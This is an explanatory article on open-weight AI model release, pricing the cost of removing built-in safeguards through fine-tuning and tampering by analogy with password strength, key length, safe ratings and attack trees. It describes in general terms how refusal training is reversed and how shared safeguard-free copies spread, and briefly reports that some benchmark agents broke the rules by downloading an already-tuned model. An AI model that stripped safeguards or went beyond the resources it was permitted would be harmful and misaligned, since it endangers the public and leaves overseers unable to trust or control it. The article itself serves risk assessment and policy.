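# Weighing the cost of breaking safeguards when deciding whether to publish AI model weights

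## What changes when model weights are published

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained numerical parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all published such models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps its weights private and lets customers use the models through a service. Most developers, whether or not they publish weights, build in safeguards intended to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks such as writing malicious software or making a weapon. Once the weights are published, anyone can work on removing those safeguards in private for as long as they like, and someone willing to spend enough will succeed. The decision to publish therefore depends partly on how much removal costs and who would find it worth paying for.

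### Weights, fine-tuning and access

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a long series of arithmetic operations, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A large model has billions of them, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). During training, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text, measures how badly it predicts each next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The same weights store both the model's knowledge and its behavior, so there is no separate list of forbidden subjects that a developer could lock.

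Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It usually takes only a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training. A company might fine-tune a model on its own documents to teach it the company's vocabulary, and developers use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can also use it to undo that teaching. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity to restore what a safeguard suppressed, and fine-tuning is the best-known way to do it. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless material brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe.

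Users reach a closed model only through its developer's chatbot or application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that the developer of a closed model can change, limit or withdraw it and can observe its users, whereas an open-weight model is a file that people can adapt and pass on. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control a customer's dealings with the helper, while others let the customer take the helper home.

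The distinction between open and closed models is somewhat blurry, because some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API. Several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite used this kind of access. But the company still holds the altered model and can switch it off.

The developer of an "open" model may publish its weights but not the data or code that produced them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report in which Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases. None of them came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. People who download the weights may also lack the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or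 more specialised processors. Most people who want to use a model of that size have to rent hardware or go to a hosting company.

### Which safeguards survive

Safeguards either run outside a model or are built into it. The table lists the main types and what happens to each when the weights are published.

| Safeguard | How it works | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| *Around the model* | | |
| Account bans and identity checks | The company screens customers and shuts out those who misuse the service | Lost, since a downloaded copy needs no account |
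| Monitoring | The company looks for patterns of misuse across its traffic | Lost for every copy on a private machine |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs screen requests and answers | The developer can supply them, and the user can leave them off |
| *Inside the model* | | |
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, while the underlying knowledge stays in its weights | Travels with the weights, but is often easy to reverse |
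| Suppression of knowledge | Further training makes dangerous knowledge hard to draw out | Travels with the weights, and resists tampering to varying degrees |
| Pretraining data filtering | The developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns them | Travels with the weights, and an attacker has to supply what is missing |

Developers of closed models combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth. Once the weights are published, anyone who wants to avoid the deployment and monitoring safeguards can run the model without them, leaving only the safeguards built in during training.

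The outer safeguards still have some value. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that users can trivially disable filters released alongside a model, but that these filters still help against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and give companies ready-made parts for products built on the model. A hosting company can also run filters and close accounts on its own servers, but these measures affect only the people who choose that host.

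The inner safeguards differ mainly in what they leave in the weights for a tamperer to recover. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and changes only the model's tendency to share it, which helps explain why AISI could describe current fine-tuned safeguards as reversible within minutes. Suppression targets the knowledge itself, but, as Casper and colleagues note, researchers have found it hard to remove knowledge once a model has absorbed it. Filtering avoids this difficulty by removing the material before training. If the model never read it, an attacker has to find suitable documents and pay to train the model on them.

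AISI reports that in its joint work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. This result does not carry over to every case. Casper and colleagues point to a study of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, in which one version of filtering was ineffective. They judge that filtering works better on whole fields of science or engineering than on narrow topics or on general tendencies such as toxicity. They also consider cybersecurity an open problem because the knowledge used to attack a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge used to defend it.

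Some developers are nevertheless trying to limit cyber capability. Maier reports that Moonshot measured and reduced the ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) before publishing its weights. Unlike an account ban, such a reduction at least carries over to every copy of the weights.

### Why release is a special decision

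When a product's faults come to light after launch, its maker can usually issue a fix or a recall, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Outside testers found an updated version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the copies already downloaded. It could have closed the download page, which AISI thinks would still slow a model's spread, or published a better model in the hope that users would switch. Anyone who already had the faulty version and wanted to keep using it could still have done so.

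The publisher also can no longer see what people do with the model. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company banned and reported accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. A company whose model runs on other people's machines would probably never have seen the activity or had the chance to step in. Casper and colleagues say that scattered, private use also makes it harder to study the risks of open models and weigh them against the benefits. So a short record of harm from open-weight models is weak evidence that little harm occurred. Researchers are working on ways to trace models, such as marks hidden in the weights. AISI likens these to fingerprints in criminal forensics, which are useful even though a careful person can get round them.

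Publishing weights also makes safeguards harder to repair. Closed models have many flaws too. Many of these are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards without changing its weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In tests that the *International AI Safety Report* describes, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. Closed models are protected largely because their developers can fix a flaw for every user at once, on the day someone finds it. After publishing a model's weights, a developer can't fix the copies people already have, so the original safeguards have to withstand every method that anyone devises later. The developer can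 release a corrected version, but it helps only if people choose to use it.

For these reasons, developers have to do their checking before release. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because it judged the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API in late October and published the weights on November 4. Such a delay lets a developer watch real use while it can still decide not to publish the weights, and Casper and colleagues list staged release among the methods worth developing. But the developer cannot learn from this how the model will behave once someone has altered it, because customers of a service do not hold the weights. AISI therefore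 wants auditors to have full access before an open release and to test the model after hostile fine-tuning. No rule requires all developers to do this. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, found large differences in safety practice between developers and no commonly adopted standards.

### How much effort, against whom, for how long

Casper and colleagues write that a user with enough data and enough fine-tuning can undo the inner safeguards of any model, so the practical aim is to make harmful tampering "sufficiently onerous". If they are right, it is more useful for a developer to ask how much effort tampering must take, which users it must deter, and for how long, than whether a safeguard can be broken.

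The circumvention cost of a safeguard is everything an attacker must put in or risk to get past it and gain a useful dangerous capability: computing, data, skill, time, and the chance of getting caught. Security engineers have long used a similar measure, the work factor, for locks and ciphers. One component of circumvention cost is tamper resistance, which is the amount of effort it takes to restore the suppressed behaviour or knowledge by tampering. Tamper resistance comes in degrees.

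The cost of breaking a model's safeguards can stop a curious teenager but be trivial for a well-funded criminal group, so it matters whom the safeguards are meant to stop. The people who misuse a model also need not be the ones who broke its safeguards, since one person can remove them and post the modified model for everyone else.

How long a safeguard delays misuse depends partly on what other models are available. If a safeguard would hold for a year, but another developer publishes an equally capable model without it after four months, the delay is about four months. The lag between closed and open models also determines how long defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats it as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

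That lag is currently a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it as the time since a public closed model first matched an open model's score on a common capability index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores sooner with private models, in which case the real lag is longer.

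Other estimates of the lag differ somewhat. In mid-2026 AISI put it at 4 to 7 months for cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's running list of its findings, gives an average lag of four months in general capability in May 2026 and 6 to 7 months in cyber capability in October. The gap may also widen soon. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open ones, could lag by up to nine months if tighter controls on chips and on learning from rivals' outputs take hold.

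These figures describe the largest open models, running on data-centre hardware. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model that fitted on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. An attacker who can afford only one server or one graphics processor is therefore further behind the frontier than one who can run the largest open models.

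## How security engineers put a price on an attack

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a tutorial on protecting information in computers, which engineers still cite for its list of design principles. Eight of the principles were about computers, and two more came from physical security. One of those two was the work factor, the principle that a designer should compare the cost of getting around a protection with the resources of a potential attacker. Smith (2012) reviewed the list for an IEEE magazine and found that most analysts and developers had come to accept the work factor.

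Saltzer and Schroeder used the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds at a terminal would need about 26 days of nonstop work to try them all. A computer that tries a million a second would need less than half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder thought such a password might be adequate against the typist but only a minor barrier where industrial espionage or military secrets were at stake. A designer therefore can't say how strong a password is without saying who will attack it and with what equipment.

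Saltzer and Schroeder also said that the principle applied only imperfectly to computers. The work factor can be calculated when an attacker has to try the possibilities one by one. But many computer protections can be defeated with little effort by someone who finds a mistake in the program or waits for the hardware to malfunction, and Saltzer and Schroeder knew of no reliable way to estimate how long that search or wait would last. Smith thinks engineers have since learned enough about other kinds of flaw to use the work factor more widely, but he concedes that the figures "often defy direct comparison". For example, guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both involve trial and error, but nobody has a way to convert the effort of one into the effort of the other.

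A developer can count the examples and hours of computing that a given fine-tuning method needs to undo a safeguard by tampering with a model's weights, but a cleverer method can later make that count obsolete.

### Affordable attacks and profitable attacks

People who compare an attacker's costs and resources often confuse two tests, though a protection can pass either one and fail the other. It passes the affordability test if the attack costs more than the attacker can spend. It passes the profitability test if the attack costs more than the attacker can expect to gain, which is the value of success multiplied by its probability.

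*Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, by Buldas, Laud and colleagues, gives the example of an attack on a company that costs $14,000 to prepare. The attack has a one in ten chance of working, and success is worth $150,000 to the attacker. Almost any rival business could afford that, so the company's protection fails the affordability test. At first it also seems to fail the profitability test, because the attacker gains a tenth of $150,000 on average, or $15,000, which leaves an average profit of $1,000.

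But the attacker might also get caught. After a successful attack the chance is 1% and the penalty $200,000, or $2,000 on average. After a failed one the chance is 10% and the penalty $10,000, or $1,000 on average. Buldas and colleagues put all of this into one formula:

Expected outcome = −C + p(G − π₁) − (1 − p)π₀

Here C is the cost of the attack, p its chance of success and G the gain, while π₁ and π₀ are the average penalties after success and after failure. With the figures above, the attacker can expect −14,000 + 0.1 × (150,000 − 2,000) − 0.9 × 1,000, an average loss of $100. An attacker who cares only about money and knows these figures will leave the company alone, even if they can easily afford the attack.

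The margin is thin. If success were worth $152,000 instead of $150,000, the attacker would expect to gain $100. Without the penalties, the expected profit would return to $1,000. Removing the penalties is the more relevant change for published weights, because someone who alters a downloaded model on a private machine runs little risk of getting caught until they use it.

Suppose instead that success is worth $500,000 and the attacker has $5,000 in savings. The expected profit is now $34,900, but the attacker can't pay for the attempt. The protection works only because the attacker lacks money, so it may fail once the attacker finds a backer or the price of the attack falls.

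### Budgets, points, minutes and prices

Cryptographers have applied the affordability test with unusual precision. An encryption key is a secret number that unlocks a scrambled message, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In the mid-1990s the US government generally allowed companies to export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) examined the effect of this limit in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* by listing attackers by budget and working out what each could break. The times below for the three richest attackers assume custom-made chips.

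| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a 40-bit key | Time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker using idle computers | Tiny | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hacker with one programmable chip | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 18 months | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
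| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The 56-bit column describes the Data Encryption Standard (DES), then perhaps the most widely used cipher in the world. A small business with off-the-shelf chips would have paid about $5,000 for each DES key it found. A corporate department that spent $300,000 on custom chips and kept them busy for three years would have paid about $38 per key. The initial outlay was large, but each further break cost little. It is worth spending more to break a protection that more people use. Blaze and colleagues thought an outlay of $300 million would be hard to justify against a single target but entirely reasonable against a cipher used worldwide.

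For longer keys, the profitability test also matters. With $300 million of equipment, an intelligence agency could have found a 75-bit key in about 70 days, or five keys a year at $19 million each. The agency could have afforded this, but very few messages are worth that much to read.

The group then assumed that the computing power a given sum could buy would double every 18 months, or about 13 times in 20 years. Each doubling cancels one bit of key length, so the group added roughly 14 bits to the 75 and recommended keys of at least 90 bits. The advice was easy to follow because encrypting with a long key takes hardly more computing than encrypting with a short one. Developers of AI models have no comparable way to make tampering thousands of times harder with a little more effort.

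The table depends on attackers having to try the keys one by one, with no shortcut. Blaze and colleagues admitted that cryptographers would call this a rash assumption and that many would recommend keys at least twice as long. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul objected to the budgets, arguing that an organisation can rarely identify its attackers, let alone gauge their power. They instead assumed that DES was adequate for commercial use until 1982 and extrapolated from there. This avoids guessing at budgets, but it needs an old protection that people agree was adequate.

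Outside cryptography, computing is seldom the main expense of an attack. Evaluators who test security products therefore rate "attack potential" under Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), an internationally recognised set of rules. They give an attack points for each thing it requires and add them up. No Magic, whose engineering software includes a rating of this type, lists elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity (the access an attacker needs to the target) and equipment. A European standard, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), also includes a method for calculating attack potential.

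Points let an evaluator compare an attack that needs a rare expert for a week with one that needs an amateur and an expensive machine. They are still judgements and leave out what the attack is worth. They also show what a developer gives up by publishing weights. The hardest part of attacking a bank's payment terminal may be getting enough time alone with it. Someone with a copy of a model has unlimited access to it, so the window of opportunity adds nothing to the difficulty.

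Makers of safes measure resistance in minutes. UL (2009), the American testing organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, sorts burglary-resistant safes into classes from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6. The letters stand for the means of attack (tools, torches, explosives) and the first number for the minutes the safe must resist. "X6" means that testers attack all six sides, while for a plain TL-15 or TL-30 they attack only the door and front face. The retailer Safe and Vault Store explains that the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary would take far longer than the rating suggests.

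The testers also have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works, according to Safe and Vault Store. The rating therefore describes resistance to a well-prepared attacker and doesn't depend on keeping the design secret. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that computer security not depend on secret designs either, partly because they thought it unrealistic to keep the workings of any widely distributed system secret. They noted that people used to military security disagreed, believing that a secret design could make an attack more expensive and raise the attacker's risk of detection. A developer who publishes weights has to assume, as the safe ratings do, that attackers know the design.

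A safe that can resist attack for half an hour is useful to a shopkeeper whose alarm will bring the police in twenty minutes, but much less useful in an empty building where nobody is coming. The hours or days that a safeguard adds to tampering with a model are also less useful, because nobody is on the way to interrupt it. The delay helps only if it makes the attacker give up or if defenders use the time to prepare. For safes, insurance helps connect resistance time with money. The *Guide to Physical Security* (1980), an American manual on safes and vaults, covers their classification together with the insurance factors to consider when choosing one.

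Engineers can also look at market prices where attacks are bought and sold. Software companies pay rewards to people who report security flaws, and brokers buy working exploits to resell. If exploits for a product sell only for large sums, they are probably scarce. Buldas and colleagues expected every attack to have a price eventually, as trade in attacks grew.

A low price doesn't necessarily mean that the target was poorly secured, though. Herley's article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* cites a market in which criminals paid around $100 to $180 per thousand hijacked computers in developed countries, or less than 20 cents each. Sellers reportedly asked fractions of a penny on the dollar for stolen bank credentials. Herley explains that passwords are easy to steal but hard to turn into cash. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so a thief has to recruit "money mules",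 who receive the money and send it on in a form that banks can't reverse. Each mule can make only one or two transfers. The low price of a password thus reflects what buyers can do with it as well as how easily thieves can get one. A seller who can copy the goods for nothing, as with an altered model, may charge even less.

### The cheapest way in

Most targets can be attacked in more than one way. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe, which a thief can open by picking the lock, cutting through the safe, learning the combination, or arranging for someone to install it badly. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below, each divided into its own steps. The cost is that of the cheapest branch when any one of several is enough, but when the attacker has to complete several steps, the costs of those steps are added together.

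Making the cheapest attack more expensive helps a defender only until another attack becomes the cheapest. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's pay and the necessary bribe goes up to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because it is now cheaper to hire thugs to threaten the person. A further pay rise would not increase that cost. The X6 safes make sense for the same reason, since a thick door is of limited use on a safe with a thin back.

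Schneier applied the method to PGP, an email encryption program whose users worried about whether their keys were long enough. His tree included much easier ways to read someone's messages than breaking the encryption, such as recording the victim's keystrokes or planting a malicious program that captured the screen. A longer key raised the cost of breaking the encryption, which was already the most expensive attack, but didn't change the cost of the easier ones.

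Buldas and colleagues kept the tree but changed the arithmetic. In their main example, a competitor wants to steal a company's unfinished software and bring it to market first. The competitor can get the code by bribing a programmer, hiring a hacker or hiring a burglar. In their version, the attacker picks the route with the best expected outcome, which may not be the cheapest, because a cheap burglar may nearly always fail. The competitor must then turn the stolen code into a finished product, which Buldas and colleagues estimate would cost about $1 million and have a 90% chance of success. When an attack needs several steps, they add the costs and multiply the probabilities, so an attack with many fairly likely steps can still be unlikely to succeed.

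Removing the safeguard from a published model is one branch of a similar tree. This may be cheap, but the attacker also needs hardware to run the model, enough skill to use its answers, and for some purposes materials and a place to work. These also count towards the circumvention cost. Other branches bypass the safeguard altogether. If a developer raises the cost of tampering from $1,000 to $100,000, but another model offers the same help for $2,000, the attacker's cost rises by only $1,000 because they can use the other model.

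Which branch is cheapest also depends on the attacker. Schneier pointed out that organised criminals may risk prison and terrorists may accept certain death, while bored graduate students will generally not resort to bribery or blackmail. The attacker's skill matters too. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an excerpt from a handbook on server security, warns that the dollar costs in such trees usually assume that the attacker has to hire help. An expert attacker mostly spends time rather than money. A developer who calculates a single cost for breaking a safeguard is therefore assuming a particular attacker, even if the developer doesn't say so.

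### Objections to the calculation

Some attackers want revenge or political terror rather than money, and the formula above has no obvious number for those motives. Buldas and colleagues accepted that terrorism fitted their model badly, but were somewhat reassured by a 2004 report that linked only 1% of threats against information systems to terrorist motives. That figure is less reassuring when the worst outcome is mass death, because a rare attacker can account for most of the expected harm. *Schneider on Security* ranks threats from least to most dangerous, largely by resources, but warns that motivation or passion can make up for missing funds.

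The affordability test still works for these people. A fanatic may put an unlimited value on success, but has limited money, skill and time. For such attackers, the developer can drop the profitability test and ask what they could do with everything they have, including unpaid helpers. These resources are hard to estimate. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi et al., 2015) notes that attackers who choose their targets individually are few, that nobody can predict their motives, and that there is little data for checking a model of them. For these cases it puts more emphasis on planning how to react to an attack, but a developer has far fewer ways to react once the model's weights are public.

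Unknown flaws are a more serious problem for the calculation. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about them long ago, and no later method has removed the problem. When testers report that a protection costs $50,000 to break, they mean that this is the least anyone has managed so far. Someone may find a way to do it for $500. The figure is therefore a ceiling on the true cost, and further testing can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Schneier advised having someone else check the attack tree for missing branches, over several months if necessary, but admitted that one could still forget an attack. Cryptographers leave a margin, for example by using extra-long keys or encrypting a message three times with different keys. Outside review and margins both help, but neither measures the remaining error.

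An opposing objection is that counting feasible attacks makes the world look more dangerous than it is. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley ask why most of the many internet users who neglect basic precautions come to no harm in a given year. They answer that attackers who target large numbers of users need to make a profit on average, so a few easy victims aren't enough to make an attack worthwhile.

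Security engineers estimate what an attacker could expect to earn, for example from people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of users do so, that a program could find the dog's name online for 1% of users, and that it could find the bank username for 1%. Multiplying these rates gives one vulnerable account in a million. If that account holds $100 and a hundred attackers try the same thing, each can expect about $1 for going through a million people. The attack would work every time on the vulnerable account, but careless users escape because the attacker can't tell them from careful ones in advance.

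Finding the right victims can be the largest obstacle. Herley calculates that when one person in 100 is profitable, a set of clues that identifies a profitable target 90% of the time would succeed only 0.09% of the time if one person in 100,000 were profitable. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs people whose unusually high value is visible from outside.

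Attacks also go unused because easier ones exist. Florêncio and Herley mention researchers who found a way to make payment terminals accept a European bank card without its PIN. Criminals had little reason to use it, since European shops also accepted American cards, which had no such protection. Some other attacks work technically but fail when the bank notices the odd transaction and stops it.

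This reasoning applies only partly to AI models. It depends on there being many victims with different protections, but all copies of a published model are the same, so an attacker who breaks one has broken them all. Florêncio and Herley treat attacks on one particular target separately. There the attacker picks whatever method offers the best chance of success for the cost, so the target can't neglect any defence. Removing a model's safeguards looks like this kind of attack. Making money with the altered model looks more like attacking many possible victims, because a fraudster who has the model still has to find victims and get paid.

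Herley also says that cost offers no protection when an attack costs nothing or the prize has unlimited value. He argues that neither condition is ever fully met in financial crime. Published models can come closer to both, since copying someone else's altered version costs almost nothing and some attackers want things that have no price. He advises putting defences first where attacks are clearly succeeding, and accepting that some judgements will come after the fact.

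## The attacker's calculation when weights are public

Once someone has downloaded a model, they run little risk of getting caught breaking its safeguards, so the remaining obstacles are the computing, data, skill and time required.

### Computing, data, skill and time

Computing is the easiest expense to price. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of an H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre processor, at $2.50 to $3 an hour. The bill grows with the size of the model and the amount of text the attacker must train it on. A small model needs only one processor, but renting 64 of them, the number Mozilla lists for running Kimi K3, would cost up to $192 an hour at that price.

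An attacker's data costs depend on the safeguard. Refusal training can be undone with only enough examples to change how the model responds, but undoing pretraining data filtering requires the missing documents, and some specialist material is expensive or private.

Skill and time are harder to estimate in money. Somebody has to choose the examples, set up the training, notice when it has gone wrong and start again. An expert spends evenings and weekends on this, while anyone else has to learn how or hire help.

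AI agents, which are models that can run programs and carry out long tasks on their own, now do much of that work. Rank and colleagues gave agents a small model that had finished its main training but had not learned to follow instructions. Each agent had one H100 processor, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. It received no starter code, training data or settings. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 prepared a four-billion-parameter model for a programming test. Its first attempt ran out of time, so it cut the training set from about 200,000 examples to 20,000 and tried again. After nine hours and 20 minutes, the score had risen from zero to 37%. The agent cost $4.62 to run and the processor at most about $30, which together is less than most engineers would charge for ten hours of work.

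The agents were still well behind human specialists. The best one averaged 23.2% across seven tests, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had tuned. By November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had raised the average to 39.0%, using several cooperating agents built on GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model. Z.ai publishes weights, and an attacker who runs an open-weight agent doesn't need an account that a company could close.

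These were harmless tasks on models of no more than four billion parameters, and a program could score each attempt immediately. Someone trying to restore dangerous knowledge may have no such test and may not know enough to tell a good answer from a confident but wrong one. Agents also do little to reduce the other two expenses. They can find and clean public documents but can't supply unpublished ones, and the attacker still has to rent the processors. As agents improve, computing and hard-to-find data will therefore make up more of the circumvention cost.

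### One removal for everyone

Film and software companies faced a similar problem with copy protection. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft assumed that some users will obtain a copyable version of any widely distributed film, song or program, that people will copy it if they can and find it interesting, and that fast connections link those people. Under these assumptions, a protection has to withstand the most capable user, because everyone else can copy that user's result.

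Biddle and colleagues called the worst case "break once, break everywhere", in which a method that defeats one copy of a protection defeats all of them. DVD scrambling was their main example. Code that undid it spread through websites and newsgroups and appeared on T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such a tool. The computer scientist Edward Felten, writing on Freedom to Tinker (2002), found the argument persuasive but old, and said that independent security experts had agreed on it for several years.

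The same reasoning applies to published weights. In a shared break, one party removes a safeguard and others copy the result at almost no cost. Suppose removing a safeguard costs $5,000 and 1,000 people would like the altered model. It is worth $100 each to 990 of them, $1,000 each to nine, and $6,000 to the last. If everyone had to remove the safeguard separately, only the last person would do it, and the safeguard would stop the other 999. But if that person posts the altered model, the safeguard stops nobody, and all 1,000 people have the model at an average cost of $5.

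In this example the developer would have to raise the cost above $6,000 to make any difference. Even that might not be enough if someone can sell the altered model. A seller who charged all 1,000 people $100 would take in $100,000 and could afford to spend far more than any single user would, though the first few buyers might give copies away.

The person most willing to remove a model's safeguards may be a hobbyist who means no harm. Some people enjoy the challenge, and others are annoyed by a model that refuses innocent questions. Penalties for misuse won't deter people who don't plan to misuse the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but once someone shares a model without them, these users need only find the file. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models that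 people had fine-tuned to have no safeguards and posted on one popular sharing site. Even some of the agents in Rank and colleagues' study broke the rules by downloading a model that someone else had already tuned.

When many people are interested in a model, someone will probably remove its safeguard and post the result, even if few are willing to do the work. If each of n interested people independently has a probability q of doing this, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at one in a thousand, that chance is 63% among 1,000 people and more than 99.99% among 10,000.

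But the hobbyist's work doesn't help every attacker equally. Once someone has removed a model's refusals, the altered model may answer a fraudster as readily as a novelist. If the developer has filtered documents on dangerous biology out of the training data, someone has to train the model on that subject, and a person who only wants fewer refusals has no reason to do so. Far fewer people would therefore undo this safeguard, though they could include legitimate biologists who want a more useful model and share it without thinking of the consequences.

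How quickly copies spread also matters. Biddle and colleagues thought that even a weak protection could be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups. They also expected large files to spread less easily. A film was awkward to download in 2002, as a 1.56-terabyte model is today. Companies that sold protected films and music had an advantage over a developer who publishes weights, because they could change their systems after a break, and satellite broadcasters changed their keys every few seconds.

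A safeguard can be worth having even if someone will eventually break it. heise online's *Games* describes a study by William Volckmann of Denuvo, a copy-protection system for computer games. When someone cracked a game within 12 weeks of its release, its revenue was on average 15% lower than that of comparable uncracked games. After 12 weeks, games earned so little that a crack made practically no difference. A few months of protection was therefore nearly as good as permanent protection. The same isn't true for a dangerous AI capability, which doesn't lose its value so quickly.

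### Retraining and substitution

An attacker won't pay more to remove a safeguard than it would cost to train an equivalent model from scratch. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model of DNA sequences, cost an estimated $10 million to train, so a safeguard on it that cost $50 million to remove would be no better than one that cost $10 million. The most an attacker would pay is probably lower than the full training cost, because much of a model's general training is irrelevant to any particular misuse and the attacker can leave most of that out.

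An attacker can also train a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the computing. Large modern models may not compress so well. But if distilling them saved nearly as much, the retraining limit would be a small fraction of what the original developer spent.

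For most attackers, the nearest substitute sets a lower limit than retraining does. It might be another open-weight model, a jailbreak of a closed one, a textbook or a paid expert. The price that matters to the attacker is whichever of these is smallest:

Effective cost = min(removal cost, retraining cost, cost of the best substitute)

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists further routes to a substitute: stealing weights, waiting for a leak, buying access through intermediaries, or using a foreign competitor's release. Having several routes shortens the average wait. If two independent routes each take two years on average, with a constant chance of opening at any moment, the first opens after one year on average.

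Commey distinguishes between sophisticated and opportunistic attackers. A state agency or an organised criminal group can pursue all these routes. An opportunist mostly takes what is freely available, so a safeguard can keep a capability from opportunists long after sophisticated attackers have found it elsewhere. Even opportunists may not have to wait long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year.

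A substitute also has to be good enough for the task. Commey gives the example of a model that can replace another for finding security flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion by itself. A general capability index isn't enough to judge this, because two models with the same overall score may differ a great deal in biology, especially if only one developer filtered its data.

### How fast the cost falls

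A safeguard that costs $10,000 to remove today will probably cost less in a few years, as computing gets cheaper and methods improve. If the cost falls by the same factor every year, a developer can work backwards from the attacker's budget:

Cost needed today = budget × (yearly decline factor)^years

Suppose the developer wants to keep out attackers with $10,000 for three years while others prepare defences. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year and nothing else changes, the cost of removing the safeguards falls by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7, over that time, so it has to start at about $27,000. Better training methods and data may also cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. The cost would then fall by a factor of 4.2 each year, or about 74 over three years, so it would have to start at about $740,000.

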